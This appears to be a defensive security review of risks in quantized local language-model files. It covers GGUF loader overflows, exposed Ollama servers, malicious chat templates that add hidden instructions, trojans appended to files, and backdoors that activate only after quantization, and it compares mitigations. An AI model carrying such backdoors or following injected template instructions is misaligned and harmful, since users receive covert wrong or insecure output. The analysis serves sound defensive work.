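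ReQOR feeds harmless prompts to the quantized model and compares each layer's output with the full-precision layer's output for the same input. It then stores a correction for the largest differences alongside the quantized weights. A defender can use it without knowing what the attack does, but needs the full-precision model, which someone who downloads only a GGUF file doesn't have.

The full version also raised the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB in one set of tests. The same models took 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so they would take about 4.87 GiB at 16 bits, and a user with that much memory could run the 16-bit model instead. The small version needs only 2.90 GiB, which makes it more useful despite its weaker result. Seo and colleagues ran their main tests on INT8, NF4 and FP4, so their results are weak evidence about GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ. They also didn't test ReQOR against models designed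 to get past it.

Changing the format or retraining the model is not a reliable defense. Dardini and colleagues aimed an attack at INT8, then used NF4 instead. The share of swapped terms fell from 86.44% to 5.46% in one translation model, but only from 83.99% to 46.33% in another. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* describes a version of the attack that survives further training by the user.

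### Comparing the two versions

Li and colleagues propose running the same test questions through the full-precision and quantized versions and counting the answers that change from right to wrong. They count these separately for each type of question, because a good average can hide a failure on one type. The operator has to test the exact quantized configuration they will run, and repeat the test after changing it.

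Quantization can change a model's behavior without an attack, so a difference between the original and quantized versions doesn't prove tampering. The secure-code score of an untampered Llama 3.1 8B fell from 71.5% to 47.0% in Q2_K, although it barely changed in Q4_K_M. Security scores can also be misleading on their own. An untampered Qwen2.5-3B scored 100% for secure code in Q2_K but zero on tests of whether its code worked.

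The comparison also detects only behaviour that the questions cover. General-knowledge questions would probably miss a model that writes insecure code, and a tool-calling test without the right trigger would miss the behaviour that Liu and Yan planted.

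## How common are these flaws, and have attackers used them?

Researchers disclosed memory flaws in GGUF loaders in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but no public report seems to describe an attacker using one against a real victim. It is harder to say how common the flaws are. The largest published test of llama.cpp's loader found none, but people reading the surrounding code kept finding new ones. Counts of known flaws are out of date, and 2026 estimates of the number of publicly reachable Ollama servers differ by a factor of about 40.

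### Twelve million tests without a crash

The best evidence against alarm comes from a fuzzing campaign on llama.cpp's GGUF parser. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) reports more than 12 million runs in 24 hours with no crashes or memory errors.

The researchers gave valid GGUF files to AFL++, a fuzzing program, to alter. AFL++ records which parts of the code each altered file reaches and keeps altering the files that reach new code. A small overwrite may do no visible damage, so they also compiled the parser with AddressSanitizer to catch such errors, and with UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which reports operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined.

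In tests alongside the fuzzing, the loader rejected all 80 malformed inputs designed to test the C++ reader's checks and all 21 files with faulty dimensions, names or metadata lengths.

The paper identifies the tested version of llama.cpp only as commit 388d39f3e. That version ran recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so it probably includes most of the fixes for earlier GGUF overflows. A loader with two years of fixes should do better than the January 2024 version.

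A campaign like this can still miss a lot. It made 12 million runs, about 140 per second, in a single day, which is a short time for fuzzing. Some open-source projects fuzz their code continuously. Some overflows also happen only when several numbers in the file match. In CVE-2025-53630, the loader accepted the second tensor only if its offset equalled the padded size of the first. A fuzzer that changes the size at random must then guess the matching 64-bit offset, and 12 million guesses cover almost none of the 18 quintillion possibilities. AFL++ can copy values from failed comparisons into later inputs, which would help a great deal, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers turned this option on.

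Testing tools can also miss sizes that wrap around. Sizes in the loader are mostly unsigned integers, and the C standard defines what happens when those wrap, so UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer normally doesn't report it. A test reveals a wrapped size only if the program then accesses the wrong memory.

No malformed file in the fuzzing campaign got past the parser to model setup, so the fuzzer could not have found a flaw like CVE-2025-49847, which was in the code that copies vocabulary entries after loading. It could not have found flaws in GPU kernels either. Ibrahim and colleagues say the result covers only the version, files and parser states they tested.

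Two GGUF overflows in llama.cpp had become public in March of the same year. In August, Tokarev and Itach presented the ten flaws from their audit, described earlier, at DEF CON, and Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) carried the headline "10 Vulnerabilities Put Local AI at Risk". These flaws mostly don't contradict the fuzzing result, because none of them needs a malformed GGUF file. They involve web requests, saved conversations, threads that free each other's memory, and programs that pass bad numbers to llama.cpp. Twelve million runs of the parser would never reach that code. Together, the results suggest that the parser was in fairly good shape by mid-2026 but the engine around it was not.

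The most serious of the other findings from Ibrahim and colleagues is a missing permission check in llama-server, which involves no memory error. When an operator lets the server save conversations, a client with a valid key could restore someone else's conversation. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model repeated the other person's secret.

They also searched the server's memory after twelve users had used it in turn, and found 110 copies of prompts from 11 of them. An attacker who exploited an out-of-bounds read in such a process could therefore find text from users who had finished long before.

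### What the counts of flaws include

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*. They collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects used to build, run or connect language models, and classified each one by hand.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Share of the 529 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe loading of saved objects, such as pickle | 28 | 5.3% |
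| Code injection through prompt templates | 7 | 1.3% |
| Memory corruption while reading a model file | 6 | 1.1% |
| Writing or reading outside the intended folder when handling model files | 3 | 0.6% |

Excluding template flaws, 37 flaws (7%) concern model files, and most of these involve pickle or similar formats. Memory corruption in a parser is rare by comparison, and ordinary web flaws such as missing access checks are much more common than either.

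The count of six is probably too low. The reference list in Ibrahim and colleagues' paper includes five CVEs, CVE-2024-25664 to 25668, for heap overflows in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. Wang and colleagues give a different CVE as their example, for a crash that occurs when the loader runs out of memory for a string and continues anyway. Those two papers alone account for six, without Talos's separate CVEs or flaws in any other program. Huntr supplied 348 of the 529 in the collection, and it receives many reports about Python web applications, so the mix partly reflects which software people were paid to examine. The study appeared in 2025, so it doesn't cover any of the 2026 flaws.

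*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a larger sample but addresses a different question. It classifies 929 bugs from the public issue pages of five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, up to 1 December 2024. The model loader accounted for 21% of the bugs in vLLM and 16% in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's engine. In llama.cpp, model conversion tools accounted for the largest share, at 18%.

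Those shares show that loading and converting models is difficult to get right, but they don't mean that a fifth of vLLM's bugs are security flaws. Most of the bugs are failures that honest users ran into, such as a model architecture that the engine didn't support yet. The group closest to memory safety contains four bugs in which an engine released resources incorrectly, which Liu and colleagues warn could corrupt memory. Projects like llama.cpp also ask people to report security flaws privately, so a study of public issues will miss many of them. In one ordinary bug that is still relevant here, llama.cpp's converter accepted a broken input file and produced a model from it without any warning.

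GRIEF, a fuzzer for model servers, found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, none of which concerns a model file (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*). It sends a running server timed sequences of valid requests, some of which overlap or get cancelled halfway, and looks for crashes, long delays and answers that change when they shouldn't. The researchers ran it for eight hours on each server with one small model. Developers have confirmed 10 of the 15, and two have CVE numbers.

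The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven cases in which one request's stored state affected another request, four severe slowdowns and two crashes. GRIEF found no flaws involving model files because it never changes the model, so this result isn't evidence that model files are safe.

According to the advisory for CVE-2026-53923, one of the GPU flaws, a huge GGUF tensor might let one vLLM user's data leak into another's session, but the advisory doesn't demonstrate this. In GRIEF, Zhao and colleagues observed a similar leak without a malicious file, when a server's answer to one user stated as fact a wrong value that came from another request.

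A rising number of CVEs in these engines is also only weak evidence that the code is getting worse. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the year's CVE total for all software had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 figure, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Reports of real flaws and doubtful claims both take less work to produce now. AI helped Jeremy Brown find his flaw in Ollama, and an AI agent produced the six doubtful claims about llama.cpp's parser.

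### How many servers can strangers reach?

For flaws that an attacker triggers over a network, such as Bleeding Llama, the number of reachable servers matters more than the number of CVEs. In May 2026, Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable. On 4 July, Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet.

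Other counts come from equally varied sources. SentinelLABS produced *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) with the internet-scanning company Censys. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the independent writer insecurestack repeated a Shodan search that Talos had made seven months earlier. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan that the security company Rapid7 did in November.

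| Source of the count | Date | Ollama servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 100,706 in a search index, 8,103 of them responding |
| Talos, on Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | about 175,000 |
| insecurestack, on Shodan | April 2026 | over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | about 300,000 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, on Shodan | July 2026 | 32,723 |
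| Rapid7 | November 2026 | 7,675 |

Part of the difference is that some counts include addresses that once ran Ollama but no longer do, because home connections change address and people turn their computers off. Wang and colleagues found that only 8% of the indexed servers in their data responded. If the same share held for Cyera's 300,000, about 24,000 would be live, which is close to the Shodan counts from that spring and summer. Cyera's advisory gives no method for its figure, so this explanation is only a guess.

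Search engines also detect Ollama servers in different ways, and their detection improves over time. The same Shodan search returned 22 times as many servers in April 2026 as in September 2025. insecurestack thinks better indexing explains some of that increase, but not all. Results can also differ on where the servers are. Germany had the third most servers in April, behind China and the United States, but the most in Rapid7's scan.

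A separate Censys count makes 300,000 live Ollama servers look unlikely. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026. The automation tool n8n accounted for 113,926 of them, more than twice as many as any other product, so if Censys counted Ollama, it found fewer than 57,000 Ollama servers. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the total rose 63% in nine months.

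A few tens of thousands is therefore a more reasonable estimate than 300,000 for the number of Ollama servers open at any one time. Some of these run a version that fixes a given flaw, but owners often update late. Of the 8,103 servers that responded in Wang and colleagues' study, 5,534 (68%) ran a version with at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Most of the flaws in that study do not involve memory.

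None of these figures covers people who open a downloaded GGUF file on a laptop. Scans can't detect them, but a malformed file can reach them without an open port. There is no good estimate of how many run an outdated loader.

### From demonstrations to attacks

Every publicly reported use of these memory flaws seems to have been a demonstration in a researcher's own test environment rather than an attack. Cyera read other people's prompts from a server it had set up. Gerste ran code on a copy of Ollama compiled without address randomisation, and the person who reported CVE-2026-34159 ran a command in a test container. These demonstrations show that the flaws can do real damage under the right conditions.

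Attackers would be most likely to use Bleeding Llama, because it needs no login and Cyera described it in detail. In the flaw's official CVE record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none" but says that attackers could automate the attack. CISA made that assessment on 4 May 2026, the day the record appeared, so it doesn't cover later attacks. That month, The Hacker News described the attack as hypothetical and reported no victims.

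EPSS is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-7482 Details* lists its June estimate for Bleeding Llama as about 1%, which is higher than for 58% of known flaws but low for a flaw with a severity score of 9.1. For CVE-2026-137567, the November flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, ThreatRoundup found no public exploit and no entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, but its page dates from the day the flaw was disclosed.

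Attackers seem to have used one flaw in Ollama. *Ollama Ollama* (Torres, 2026) reported on 9 December 2026 that VulnCheck had added CVE-2026-103663 to its list of exploited flaws. The flaw is a path traversal in the function that downloads models, which means the program can be led to a file outside the folder it is supposed to use. Memory safety would not have prevented it. Neither CISA's catalogue nor the EU's equivalent listed the flaw then, and Torres had not independently confirmed the attacks. Ollama 0.35.0 fixes the flaw.

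There is much more evidence of people simply using servers that others left open. Rapid7 found signs of outsiders in the model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied, or 55%. On 3,091 of them, someone had left a model with a name like `zzvitals-beacon`, which sometimes included the server's own address. These models look like the work of an automated tool checking whether it could make changes. Another sign, found on 1,817 servers, was a model downloaded from an IP address instead of a named site. SecurityWeek mentions a separate case, investigated by Pillar Security, in which someone hijacked more than 30 language models and sold access to them.

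Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can list its models, run them, and add or copy others, so an attacker who wants free computing power doesn't need to exploit a memory flaw. Attackers who targeted people downloading models also used easier methods, since the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found relied on chat templates and a trojan stored after the weights.

A memory attack could also go unnoticed. Bleeding Llama uses ordinary requests to create and upload a model, and a server that doesn't crash keeps working normally. If a malformed file crashes an engine, the user will probably assume an ordinary bug caused it, since 65% of the bugs in Liu and colleagues' sample were crashes. The lack of reports is better evidence against widespread attacks than against a few careful ones.

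The lack of recorded attacks on these loaders so far is no sign that their flaws are unusually hard to exploit. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws in general, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic. At that rate, a set of 30 flaws would have only about a one-in-three chance of including one that attackers had used.

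## What reduces the risk, and what does each measure miss?

No single measure covers every risk. Updating and isolating the engine reduces the danger from memory errors but does nothing about harmful weights. Choosing a trustworthy source makes harmful weights less likely but doesn't fix flaws in the engine.

| Measure | Parser and GPU memory errors | Engine flaws | Malicious templates | Behaviour activated by quantization |
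| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updating the engine | Fixes known ones | Fixes known ones | Stops only those that run code through a known flaw | No effect |
| Checking sizes, offsets and indexes | Stops most | Stops some | No effect | No effect |
| Fuzzing and sanitizers | Find some | Find some | No effect | No effect |
| Container or virtual machine | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits what an agent can do | Limits what an agent can do |
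| Authentication and a private network | Keep strangers from uploading files | Keep strangers out | No effect | No effect |
| Scanning the file | Can find some malformed files | No effect | Finds some | No effect |
| Rebuilding the GGUF file | May remove some bad values | No effect | Can remove them | No effect |
| Pinned hash | Detects later changes | No effect | Detects later changes | Detects later changes |
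| Signature | Identifies the signer | No effect | Identifies the signer, if it covers the template | Identifies the signer |
| Quantizing a trusted original oneself | Avoids a stranger's malformed file | No effect | Helps if the original's template is clean | Helps only if the original is harmless |

### Updating every copy of the engine

Updating takes little effort and removes the flaws that attackers can most easily read about. The flaws described earlier that have known fixes require at least llama.cpp build b12658, Ollama 0.35.0, GPTQModel 7.3.0 and a vLLM release after 0.23.0. Finding every copy of the software is harder, since a computer may have one llama.cpp inside Ollama and another inside a different program.

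Some flaws become public before a fix exists. For example, no fix was available when Debian recorded CVE-2026-21869, the negative-number flaw in llama-server. For some other flaws without an official fix, an operator can apply the patches from Tokarev and Itach, but then has to compile llama.cpp and maintain the changes.

An update can also introduce a flaw. CVE-2026-137567, which results from a missing check, first appeared in build b11450, so older builds weren't affected. Those builds had many other flaws, though, so this is a poor reason to stay on an old version.

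### Checking numbers before using them

A loader can reject many malicious files by comparing each count with the number of bytes left in the file. For example, every GGUF string starts with an 8-byte length, so a file with 800 bytes left can contain at most 100 more strings. If the file declares a billion, the loader can reject it before reserving memory for them.

Ollama's loader lacked this comparison, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-65315*. It used string lengths, array counts and numbers of dimensions as allocation sizes, so a file smaller than 1 KB could crash the whole server. Go's memory safety prevented an overwrite but not the crash.

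These checks take almost no time compared with loading several gigabytes of weights. They fail when programmers write them incorrectly, as with the negative length in OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* and the overflowing size calculation in Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*. Size checks also can't prevent a use-after-free.

### Fuzzing and sanitizers

Fuzzing can find mistakes that reviewers overlook, especially with a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer. Sanitizers slow programs down considerably, so developers normally use them only for testing.

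A fuzzer tests only the code it reaches. *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a coverage report from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), shows that in April 2026 llama.cpp's own fuzzer for loading models ran 56 of the 1,103 functions it could in principle reach. A fuzzer for a small text-conversion tool covered 76% of the functions within its reach. Most of the code the model-loading fuzzer missed, including the code that reserves memory for the tensors, comes after a single point that it never passed. To get further, it would need test files valid enough to pass the early checks.

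GPU code is harder to fuzz. *CuFuzz* (2026), which uses AddressSanitizer to test programs written for Nvidia GPUs, reports 25 crashes from tests of seven small programs, only one of which was in a GPU kernel. The tests ran 1 to 35 inputs per second, compared with about 140 in Ibrahim and colleagues' fuzzing of the GGUF parser. None of the seven programs runs a language model, so the results give little indication of how many flaws remain in GPTQ or AWQ kernels.

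### Containers and virtual machines

A container restricts which files, devices and network addresses a program can use. A virtual machine gives the program a separate operating system. It is usually harder to escape from than a container, but it takes more memory and makes the GPU harder to use.

Running the engine in a container that can read only the model folder and can't open outgoing connections limits the damage if a malicious file takes over the engine. The attacker's code can still corrupt the model's answers, but it can't read the user's other files or contact the attacker's server. Blocking outgoing connections would also have stopped the method Cyera used in Bleeding Llama, where Ollama uploaded stolen memory to a registry.

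Isolation doesn't protect data the engine holds. If several people share a server, the same process holds their prompts and any API keys the operator put in the server's settings. A container also doesn't prevent wrong answers from a malicious template or model, but it can limit what an agent does with them if the agent's tools also run inside the container.

llamafile, Mozilla.ai's packaged version of llama.cpp, can restrict itself. According to Mozilla.ai's llamafile documentation, once the server has started on Linux, it can't open outgoing connections, change files or start other programs. It can still read any file the user can, unless the user adds the option `--confine-reads`.

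Llamafile's sandbox doesn't work on Windows or macOS, and llamafile skips it whenever it uses a GPU, because the drivers need access that the sandbox would block. Llamafile also skips it in its default mode, which combines a chat window and a server in one process. Many llamafile users therefore have no sandbox, even though the documentation describes it as on by default.

### Is isolation the user's job or the engine's?

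The llama.cpp project leaves isolation to its users. Its security policy advises them to always "execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment such as a sandbox". The policy counts a model as untrusted if its developer is unknown or it used data from unknown sources. Taken literally, this definition covers a large share of the models on Hugging Face.

The policy is ambiguous about malicious files. It covers the GGUF loader but excludes the topics in its safety advice, which include untrusted models. A maintainer could use the exclusion to dismiss nearly any report about a malicious file, but the project has published and fixed several GGUF overflows, so it doesn't seem to apply the exclusion that strictly.

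llama.cpp's security policy gave the sandbox advice in the same words before January 2026, when a change narrowed the policy's scope. The earlier version did not list the code it covered, and it accepted AI-generated reports if the sender disclosed the use of AI and reviewed the report thoroughly. The later version's stricter rules make reports easier to assess but require more work from researchers.

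Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires developers to sandbox models that process complex data, such as images, from untrusted sources. Plain text that the program only splits into tokens doesn't count as complex data. The guidelines treat the code that runs a model like any other code in a memory-unsafe language. If Chrome can verify where a model came from, developers may assume it is as safe as the rest of Chrome's code, but they still have to consider what data it will handle.

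llama.cpp's position is reasonable. Other programs build on the library, and its volunteers can't know which files, devices and connections each program needs. A restriction that suits a chat program could break a server. A sandbox built into the engine also doesn't protect against a modified copy of the engine, as Mozilla.ai warns about llamafile.

But someone who opens a GGUF file in LM Studio may not know what a container is, and advice in a GitHub repository is unlikely to reach them. The developer of the desktop program knows what access it needs and can set up the sandbox once for everyone, so the application is the most sensible place for isolation, as in Chrome. LM Studio told Fogel and colleagues that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust, which doesn't give those users a sandbox.

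### Keeping strangers off the server

An operator can keep an engine on a private network or put it behind a proxy, a separate program that checks each user's identity before passing on a request. Tokarev and Itach recommend a proxy for llama-server. Either measure would stop outsiders from exploiting Bleeding Llama and most engine flaws like those described earlier, including undiscovered ones. The operator has to do some setup and manage passwords or keys.

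Authentication doesn't protect users from each other. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a llama.cpp feature that reuses earlier work when two prompts start with the same text. This speeds up the response, so one user can guess the start of another's prompt and check the guess by timing the reply. In the tests, timing perfectly distinguished prompts that reused earlier work from those that didn't on all four models, even over a real long-distance connection. Operators whose users don't trust each other should run a separate process for each user and turn off shared caching. They should also refuse saved conversations from untrusted users, because of the overflow in the code that restores them.

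A private network is no help when a user downloads a malicious file and opens it.

### Scanning and rebuilding files

Most scanners look for known signs of an attack without running the model. For instance, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* covers templates that could run code on the user's computer, but not templates that only tell the model to give wrong answers.

Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, also looks for templates that add hidden instructions and for data after the last tensor, which he says ordinary checks can miss. One of the Mir2k files had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. The trojan in the other file was compressed and lacked the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

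gguf-radar can also build a new GGUF file with the same weights and without the hidden data. This needs disk space for a second copy. It also changes the file's hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. Rebuilding doesn't remove malware hidden in the weights themselves or behaviour that the weights produce.

Template scanners have difficulty distinguishing malicious instructions from harmless ones, because harmless templates add instructions too. An attacker can also test new wording against a free scanner before uploading a file. Scanners have to parse untrusted files, so they should run in isolation too.

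Digregorio and colleagues' tool, RE-MOAT, records requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection, and compares them with those expected while a model loads, answers or trains. In tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, it detected every type of attack tested, with almost no false alarms. It doesn't cover attacks on a model's answers, and it misses any attack that isn't triggered during the test.

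### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bytes. Pinning a hash means recording the hash of a file that someone has checked and rejecting any version that doesn't match. This takes almost no effort, and llama.cpp's policy recommends comparing hashes with a known-good value.

In the Mir2k case, someone who pinned a file on 24 November would have rejected the version with the malicious template two days later. But the file from 24 November already contained the trojan, and its hash would have matched.

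A signature connects a hash to the holder of a private key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, it lets a user verify that nobody tampered with a file in transit. It doesn't prove that the file was harmless when the publisher signed it. Mir2k, for example, could have put valid signatures on both trojans.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of fifteen model deployments through the surrounding scripts and settings, without touching the weights. A signature on the weights alone wouldn't detect such a change. This gap matters more for GPTQ and AWQ checkpoints, which usually keep the chat template in a separate file from the weights, than for GGUF, where one signature can cover both.

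The OpenSSF Model Signing format covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking signatures at download is still a manual step. Signing does not protect users who skip that step.

Liu and Tsai want converters to sign a list of everything that went into a quantized file, including the original weights, the settings, the calibration data and the build of the quantizer. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish whether the result matched, which would expose a converter who altered the weights.

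Repeating a conversion exactly is difficult because processors can round a multiplication followed by an addition either once or twice. This tiny difference can change the scale the quantizer uses. In Liu and Tsai's tests, three of four GGUF types came out differently on two kinds of processor. One compiler setting made all four match with no measurable loss of quality, but it still wasn't the default in llama.cpp as of September 2026.

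Accepting small differences instead would let some tampering go undetected. Liu and Tsai changed a few weights by amounts too small for their statistical tests to detect, and the model then answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of hot. Checking a random sample of the file is also likely to miss tampering confined to a few blocks. If 10 of a million blocks are bad, checking 10,000 random blocks has at most a 10% chance of finding a bad one.

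### What CryptoTensors adds

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends safetensors with encryption, mainly so that companies can distribute private models. Each chosen tensor gets its own key, and a master key encrypts those keys. The header stays readable, so a program can still find and load one tensor at a time. A signature protects the header from changes. The file can also carry rules about who may use it, and a separate server, the key broker, checks those rules before releasing the master key.

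The format helps detect tampering with a signature and a check value for each encrypted tensor, which reveals any change to that tensor. But some tensors can be left unencrypted. As the paper describes the format, those tensors have no check value and the signature covers only the header, so changes to their weights could go unnoticed.

The design protects the secrecy and integrity of the weights but doesn't protect the person running them. A publisher can encrypt and sign a GPTQ checkpoint that contains a group number of 900, and the kernel will receive that number after decryption. Encryption also prevents anyone without the key from scanning the weights. The loader becomes more complicated because it has to handle keys, signatures and access rules from the file. It must also get the signer's public key from an already trusted source, since an attacker could put their own key in a malicious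 file.

### Quantizing a trusted original

Users who quantize a model themselves don't have to trust someone else's conversion. Their own tools write the GGUF table or the GPTQ group numbers, so a stranger can't plant bad values there. They need enough space for the full-size original, which should be in safetensors format to avoid the risk of loading a pickle file during conversion.

Quantizing a model again will often produce a file that differs from the published one, even when neither has been tampered with. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration data from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. Quantizing with the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

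A conversion done in good faith still keeps any malicious template in the original model and activates any behaviour that the model's developer designed to appear after quantization. Adding noise to the weights before quantizing is not a reliable defence, so users have to test the quantized copy as well as the original.
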